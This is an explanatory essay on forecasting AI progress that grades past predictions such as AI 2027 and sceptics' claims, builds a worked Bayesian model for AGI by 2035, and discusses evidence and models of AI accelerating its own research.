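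### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a rapid progression from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. It is not quite a median forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. They chose concrete predictions because these are easier to discuss and test, and accepted that any particular detail might be unlikely.

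In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. It calculated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. Combined by category, quantitative progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The average over individual predictions was 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned compute, and the project didn't want compute to dominate the result.

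| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Such grades are imprecise over short periods. The scenario predicted that OpenAI would reach a certain valuation about two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months, so a delay of only four months implies progress at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

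METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasting model's central trajectory, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. The central trajectory bends upwards, reaching an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour in February, so the horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by December. Being on schedule in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that progress will match the steep part of the curve, on which the scenario depends.

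The scenario also predicted that the leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) reports that Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter and was approaching $45 billion by early May, so this prediction may have been too low.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the forecasters put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened slightly in a later AI Futures Project update.

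### Forecasts one year ahead

The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they leaned heavily towards the extrapolators. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is the source for the table's results. The last column is the actual change divided by the change the median forecaster expected.

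| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
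| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

Forecasters did well on benchmarks overall. Their one clear overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may be partly due to faulty questions in the benchmark. Epoch doubted that these had held scores near 80%, because it believed that at most 10% of the questions were faulty. OpenAI's later audit implies that about 16% are, which would make the forecast score of 88% almost unreachable for a model that hadn't memorised the answers. The same applies to *AI 2027*'s prediction of 85%.

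Revenue was the largest surprise, and only part of it came from an outdated starting figure. If forecasters had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed threefold growth, the top of the range many of them used, they would still have predicted only $19 billion.

Cotra took part and came third. She had badly misjudged the long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency but was among the best at predicting a single year. Her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), describes another forecast, from January 2026. She expected the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below 40 hours. METR's long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she added some time in case the recent, faster trend continued.

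Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours and had solved, at least occasionally, 14 of METR's 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. The new guess is hard to score because METR's suite could not measure horizons that long. In both 2020 and 2026, she gave too much weight to the slower of two plausible rates.

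### Older predictions of rapid progress

Extrapolators look worse over longer periods. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning to surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later.

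None of these men was projecting compute, so their errors are only indirect evidence about people who do. The roboticist Hans Moravec did project it. In 1988 he estimated the brain's computing power at about ten trillion operations a second and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach it before 2010. Computers did reach it in time, but they weren't intelligent, because he had underestimated how much else AI would need. Cotra made nearly the opposite mistake by underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve.

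A more recent example is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its major predictions: three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade. Those on track could still turn out wrong, so the essay deserves only limited credit so far.

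### The sceptics' dated claims

Sceptics have done worst when they named something that language models would never do. Bender and Koller gave the example of "three plus five", which a model could answer less than a year later. In January 2022, LeCun argued that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. These failures matter because both claims came directly from the theory behind the scepticism. If a theory implies that text cannot teach basic facts about objects, and models learn those facts from text, the theory loses support even if its conclusion about AGI is right.

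Marcus has a more mixed record. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* gave no date, but it was wrong if he meant the next few years. That December, he correctly predicted that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would still make up facts, reason unreliably and fall short of AGI. He has predicted the next model's faults much better than he has predicted which faults would last.

LeCun also predicted in January 2025 that within five years nobody sensible would use current language models as the central part of an AI system. Nothing in the first two years supports this, but the prediction runs until 2030.

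### Superforecasters on compute

Many people doubt rapid progress without holding any theory about pattern matching. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded their reasoning in 2022. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting politics and economics. Several questions matched inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar compared the participants' answers with Cotra's. By 2023 some of the tournament's forecasts were already inaccurate, although the participants had made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date.

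One team's median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $25 million. *Takeoff speeds update* cites an Epoch estimate that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months after that deadline, cost $400 million. By that estimate, the team's forecast was too low by a factor of 16, and Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high by a factor of about 2.5.

The written comments show that many participants took chip prices from an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than those already available. Others argued that costs had stopped rising, or that a shortage of text would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4 used about 50 times as much compute as Chinchilla. The shortage of text was a real constraint, but developers worked around it for longer than these forecasters expected.

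Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model and got a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' overall views were more sceptical than that. Their skill at forecasting elections evidently didn't carry over to a field where the main quantities grow several-fold each year. The Forecasting Research Institute has since made a similar point about its newer expert panel, whose median member seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

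### A sceptic's predictions for 2027

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) gives a long list of predictions with a deadline, which few sceptics do. Taylor Lunt, a programmer, divides human thinking into two kinds. "Shallow" thinking covers recall, arithmetic and step-by-step logic, and he believes it makes up about 90% of human thought. "Deep" thinking makes new and useful connections unconsciously. He expects language models to keep improving at shallow thinking but stall at deep thinking, because they have few layers for their width and keep no internal state between tokens except the text they have written.

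His predictions for the end of 2027 vary in how easily anyone could score them:

| Prediction | Can outsiders score it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can use AI to make a 2025-quality game in a month by July 2027 | Yes, given an agreed standard of quality |
| The market for AI companions at least doubles | Yes |
| AI does not outperform most AI researchers or coders | Partly, depending on the test |
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | Partly, by survey |
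| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident" | No, because any success could count as an accident |
| Models make mistakes that a five-year-old would never make | No, because one odd error would be enough |

Lunt also predicted that AI would be able to beat many video games it had never played, so GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't count against him. The new results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with his forecasts. If mathematicians confirm that some of them are important, he would have to call them accidents or reclassify the work as shallow thinking. Language models are also clearly not plateauing on benchmarks in 2026, though his forecast has another year to run.

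### How much weight the record can bear

The forecasts that have come due provide far fewer independent tests than there were questions. One event, the arrival of reasoning models, raised scores on mathematics, programming and computer use together, so a forecaster who expected it gets credit many times. If one side had faced only five independent tests and passed four, that would be weak evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin would get at least four right 19% of the time.

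People also remember forecasts selectively. A bold prediction that comes true makes its author famous, while most failed ones are forgotten. *Takeoff speeds update* acknowledges that people in the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community had already predicted short timelines in 2016, after DeepMind's AlphaGo. Authors who grade their own forecasts can also choose how to combine the results, as the *AI 2027* team did openly. Surveys that fix every question in advance are the best protection against both problems.

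Benchmark forecasts can be checked within months, while forecasts about employment or growth can take decades, so the forecasts resolved so far mostly test the part of the argument that matters least to the dispute. Epoch found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 made about as accurate forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later. Someone can also predict high scores and still believe that they mean little, as Lunt does. A good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast, but it can't show which camp is right about AGI.

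The camps' expectations differ more on revenue, how much AI speeds up engineers, and whether employers accept its work. Revenue has exceeded even the optimists' forecasts. The measured speed-up for engineers has been smaller than *AI 2027* predicted, and clients still reject most of the work agents do on whole projects.

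## Combining the evidence into one forecast

To turn evidence about compute, benchmarks, experiments and past forecasts into a probability, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each piece. Forecasters can be tempted to judge unwelcome evidence more strictly. Writing the judgements down as numbers makes them easier to check and lets two people see exactly where they disagree. The probabilities in the worked example below are only illustrative.

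### A model with three hypotheses

The forecaster first sets a target and a date. Here the target is AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and the date is the end of 2035, nine years from December 2026.

Next the forecaster writes down hypotheses about current methods, meaning language models with reinforcement learning, long inference and tools:

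- Sufficient: current methods will reach the target if developers keep increasing the inputs.
- New idea: current methods will keep improving, but reaching the target takes at least one more major advance.
- Ceiling: current methods will stop improving within a few years, well short of the target.

Each hypothesis gets a prior, its probability before the next piece of evidence. The survey of 103 researchers is one rough guide to these priors. About half thought AGI needs a breakthrough, and a fifth thought current methods suffice.

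The forecaster then estimates the chance of reaching the target by 2035 if each hypothesis is true. Under Sufficient, this might be 60%, because the inputs could still grow too slowly. Under New idea, the duration rule gives an even chance of another advance as large as the Transformer within nine years. If half of such advances would supply what is missing, the chance of reaching the target is 25%. Under Ceiling, it might be 3%, to allow for a completely different method.

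| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of target by 2035 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| New idea | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| Ceiling | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.289 |

The forecast is the sum of the products, 29%.

### Updating on a test

Suppose a research group builds a private test of week-long office projects. A well-known sceptic predicts that no language model will pass it by the end of 2027, but one does. The forecaster estimates how likely this result was under each hypothesis, multiplies each likelihood by that hypothesis's prior probability, and divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to one.

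| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of passing | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| New idea | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Ceiling | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.47 | 1.00 |

With the new probabilities, the forecast rises from 29% to 41%.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. Here it is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 for Sufficient over Ceiling. The two started out equally probable, so Sufficient is now eight times as probable as Ceiling.

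If the developer had probably trained the model on very similar projects, a pass would be less surprising even if a ceiling were near. With likelihoods of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the forecast rises only to 33%. This is why it matters so much whether developers could have trained for a test, and why the ARC-AGI-3 result deserves a larger ratio than another high score on an old public benchmark.

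A forecaster who would raise the forecast after a pass has to lower it after a failure. In the untrained case, the chances of failing are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so a failure would cut the forecast to 18%. The overall chance of a pass was 47%, so the average of the two possible forecasts is 0.47 × 41% + 0.53 × 18%, which equals the starting forecast of 29%. If the average doesn't match the starting forecast, the forecaster has made a mistake or was going to count only the results that suited them.

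Some failures are weak evidence because they were likely under every hypothesis. Even someone who believes in Sufficient would expect the models of 2026 to fail most multi-week projects. If the chances of failure under the three hypotheses were 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, seeing the models fail would lower the forecast only from 41% to 39%.

### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time by 0.2 in each direction, except where a chance would fall below zero. When one prior changes, the other two stay in the same ratio.

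| Input | Range tried | Forecast before the test | Forecast after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for Sufficient | 0.1 to 0.5 | 20% to 38% | 30% to 49% |
| Prior for Ceiling | 0.5 to 0.1 | 22% to 36% | 38% to 43% |
| Chance by 2035 under Sufficient | 0.4 to 0.8 | 23% to 35% | 31% to 52% |
| Chance by 2035 under New idea | 0.05 to 0.45 | 21% to 37% | 33% to 50% |
| Chance by 2035 under Ceiling | 0 to 0.23 | 28% to 35% | 41% to 43% |

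Before the test, the prior for Sufficient affects the forecast most. After a convincing pass, the timing under Sufficient matters slightly more, and the prior for Ceiling hardly matters. Two people who have seen the same strong evidence can then discuss how long the remaining work will take rather than whether a ceiling is near.

### Common errors

Many forecasters count correlated trends as separate evidence. Suppose a pass on each of three benchmarks has likelihoods of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 under three hypotheses. If the passes were independent, together they would raise the forecast to 51% and lower the probability of a ceiling to about one in 700. But if all three scores rose because developers had started using reinforcement learning, the second and third passes add almost no evidence, and the forecast should stay near 41%.

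Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of the Automated Coder from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This made Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and each method feeds into the same model of effective compute. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views.

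Using one argument to rule out the other completely is a worse mistake. An extrapolator does this by giving Ceiling a probability of zero, and a sceptic does it by giving Ceiling 100%, which leaves zero for Sufficient and New idea. No evidence can change these probabilities, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. A sceptic who gives Ceiling 90%, Sufficient 4% and New idea 6% starts with a forecast of 7%, which should rise to 19% after the convincing pass. A sceptic who is completely sure of Ceiling stays at 3%.

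Using a single value for an uncertain rate can also make a forecaster rule out something that could happen. It takes about seven doublings to get from a 16-hour time horizon, the level in May 2026, to a working year of 2,000 hours. With a doubling time of five months, this takes 35 months, so a forecaster who used only that rate would say it won't happen by the end of 2028. If the forecaster instead gives a 30% chance to a doubling time of 89 days, METR's fastest estimate, at which seven doublings take about 20 months, the chance of it happening by the end of 2028 is at least 30%. Averaging the forecasts from several rates is better than calculating one date from the average rate.

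Greater uncertainty should usually widen the range of forecast dates for advanced AI at both ends, making both very early and very late arrival more likely. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau before 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. People who treat this uncertainty as a reason to expect no change wrongly assume that the possibilities cancel out, and their prediction that the AI of 2030 will resemble today's is itself a specific and fairly confident forecast.

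### Who bears the burden of proof

Extrapolators and sceptics often put the burden of proof on each other, so each side can claim to win if the evidence is inconclusive. Extrapolators argue that the trends have held so far, so anyone who expects a break has to prove it, while sceptics reply that the burden falls on people predicting a machine able to do every office job, because such a machine would be extraordinary.

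The three-hypothesis model has no such starting point, because every hypothesis needs a prior and the evidence changes the probability of each. More confident claims still need stronger support. With the chances in the example, a sceptic whose forecast is below 5% must be more than 90% sure of a ceiling, even if all the remaining probability goes to New idea. On the same assumption, an optimist whose forecast is above 50% must be more than 71% sure that current methods suffice.

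People who forecast from compute and algorithmic trends have to defend their often unstated assumption that capability will keep growing, and sceptics have to defend theirs that advanced AI requires real understanding.

Someone who has to act may not need a precise forecast. If preparing costs 1 million dollars and would prevent a loss of 20 million, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. A planner would then do the same thing at 29% as at 41%. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about defence planners, who prepare for a plausible and serious threat without first agreeing on its exact probability. But a low threshold for preparing is not evidence that the event is likely, and people who want action sometimes raise their forecasts to justify it.

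### When AI speeds up AI research

So far, the model assumes that research continues at its present pace. But AI companies already use their systems to write code and run experiments, so better systems could speed up the work on their successors. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues work out when this feedback would become self-sustaining. They mean that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. In their simplest calibrated version, this happens if

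*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

- *a* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort.
- *b* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- *c* is the number of ECI points gained each time the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one.

Cunningham and colleagues set *a* at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate *c* at 6.5 from how ECI scores rise with compute. So *b* has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

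Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value of *b* by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The researchers think even this is too high, because staff probably overestimate the benefit and engineering is only part of research, but they expect *b* to rise as models improve.

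The 15% threshold is uncertain. A value of 6.5 for *c* implies that a tenfold efficiency gain adds 15 ECI points, whereas the estimate from Meta's Llama models was about 8 points. Using 8 points would raise the threshold to 29%. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that efficiency gains work equally well at every scale of compute, which the experiments with older neural networks contradict.

### Evidence that research has sped up

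METR's November study of Anthropic suggests that the feedback is already substantial. According to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. From public models alone, one can still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate has not changed.

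METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which puts this measure five months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

A faster pace of AI progress doesn't show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the number is 0.8, each improvement leads to another 0.8 times as large, and the process dies out after a total gain of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five times the original improvement. If it is 1.1, the gains keep growing. Progress can therefore be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

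Naam's finding that real tasks inside OpenAI have lengthened slowly and METR's study concern different companies, which may be why they seem to conflict. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has released less detailed figures than OpenAI. Comparable data from both companies would show whether Anthropic is improving faster or the two measures capture different things.

### How explosive the feedback could be

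In some models of the feedback, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. If capability *A* grows at the rate *k* × *A*^*r*, growth is exponential when *r* is 1, and *A* reaches infinity in finite time when *r* is greater than 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the infinite result depends on treating the feedback as continuous. In reality, developers have to build each system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

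Suppose the first generation takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 and so on, never exceeds 48 months, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, every generation after the first 45 months takes three months, and only four fit into each year. If each generation doubles capability, capability then grows 16-fold a year.

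Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but pre-training takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. He therefore considers it plausible that growth would accelerate for a while, continue at a faster but steady exponential rate, and then level off. That would still be a concern, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. He also warns that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, so crossing the 15% threshold for a year would be evidence of one but not proof.

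The feedback might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ability to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that most jobs require. AI may get better at optimising its own training, where a program can check the result, without getting much better at management or legal advice. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not help in fields where nobody can score the answers automatically. An advanced system could still find a more general way to learn, which would extend the gains to other fields.

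Gains from narrow feedback can also run out. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double.

### Adding feedback to the model

Feedback changes how soon each hypothesis leads to the target, so it doesn't need a hypothesis of its own. A crude method is to treat a doubling of pace as if it gave researchers twice as many years. If the chance of success over the original period is *q* and research runs *m* times as fast, then

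new chance = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

This assumes that success is equally likely in every year of research. Starting from the 41% forecast after the successful test, METR's interval gives these results.

| Pace of research until 2035 | Chance under Sufficient | Chance under New idea | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 60% | 25% | 41% |
| 1.3× | 70% | 31% | 49% |
| 2× | 84% | 44% | 62% |
| 3× | 94% | 58% | 73% |

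The last three rows assume that the whole field speeds up as much as Anthropic seems to have, that the gain lasts nine years, and that it extends to every kind of office work. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance that all three assumptions hold with a doubled pace, and a 50% chance of no speed-up, gets about 52%. This step doesn't apply if the forecaster's original 60% already allowed for faster research.

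Expectations have changed quickly. When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A tripling would be a much larger change than the one METR now reports, so the new estimate doesn't prove the forecasters wrong.

### Why current forecasts differ

The table compares some prominent forecasts. The Metaculus dates come from the forecasting site's list of questions in late July 2026.

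| Forecaster | Made in | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
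| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because their targets differ: an Automated Coder needs to do only one kind of work. If feedback is narrow, the coder could arrive many years before AGI.

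Some forecasts assume a condition, and the chance that it fails has to be counted too. The AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecast excludes any substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 on that assumption, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance for 2027 is then 0.7 × 60% = 42%. The institute's medians are conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists by 2100, so a 50% chance by 2050 becomes roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%.

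The forecasts also disagree because their methods differ. The institute asks a panel for its judgement, while the AI Futures Project calculates dates from trends. Its simplest model assumes that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

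| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2× | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | April 2030 |

In an earlier study, METR measured uplifts ranging from 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks those measurements were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The choice of starting value shifts the forecast date by up to two years, but none of these values puts it anywhere near 2050. The method assumes that the trend continues, so it effectively assumes Sufficient.

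Two people can find out how much they disagree about priors by swapping inputs. For example, an early forecaster might have priors of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and chances by 2035 of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. A late forecaster might have priors of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.4, and chances by 2035 of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.02. These numbers are invented and don't come from either organisation.

| | Late forecaster's chances | Early forecaster's chances |
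|---|---|---|
| Late forecaster's priors | 17% | 39% |
| Early forecaster's priors | 43% | 84% |

Changing only the priors, or only the chances, closes less than half the gap. So these two could agree completely about whether current methods suffice and still be about 40 points apart.

Most of the forecasts also predate METR's study of Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo was the most optimistic of his group, giving a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November the whole group thought one was likely to arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now expects very rapid progress soon. These revisions are largely reactions to one study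 of one company, so a forecaster who has already updated on it shouldn't update again on each revision.

### What should change a forecast

Forecasters should decide in advance which observations would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest abandoning plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late if AI either independently completes software projects that last several weeks or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The table adds other observations. The 15% threshold comes from Cunningham and colleagues, and the remaining thresholds are judgements based on current trends.

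| Observation | Raise the forecast if | Lower the forecast if |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per ECI point | It exceeds 15% | It is still 9% or less at the end of 2027 |
| Best ECI score | It rises by more than 20 points in a year | It rises by fewer than 7 points in a year while compute still triples |
| Freelance projects that agents complete acceptably on the Remote Labor Index | More than 50% by the end of 2028 | Less than 10% at the end of 2028 |
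| Length of real tasks that AI handles inside AI companies with 80% success | It doubles in under six months, twice in a row | It takes more than a year to double |
| Learning over three months in one job | A system improves as much as a new employee | Systems still stop improving within two weeks at the end of 2028 |
| Time to build each new generation of base model | It falls below three months | It is still more than a year at the end of 2028 |
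| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | It grows by more than 50% in 2028 | It grows by less than 10% in any year before 2029 |

Some of these observations overlap. Faster research would probably raise the ECI as well, so the two together deserve little more weight than either alone. AI companies hold much of the data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and inference. As an easier substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

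A threshold is more useful when the forecaster estimates how likely it is to be met under each hypothesis. Suppose the chance that agents complete more than half of the freelance projects by the end of 2028 is 50% under Sufficient, 15% under New idea and 1% under Ceiling. Meeting the threshold would raise the original 29% forecast to 49%, while missing it would lower the forecast to 23%. Only seven years would then remain until 2035, so the forecaster would also have to revise the chance of reaching the target under each hypothesis.
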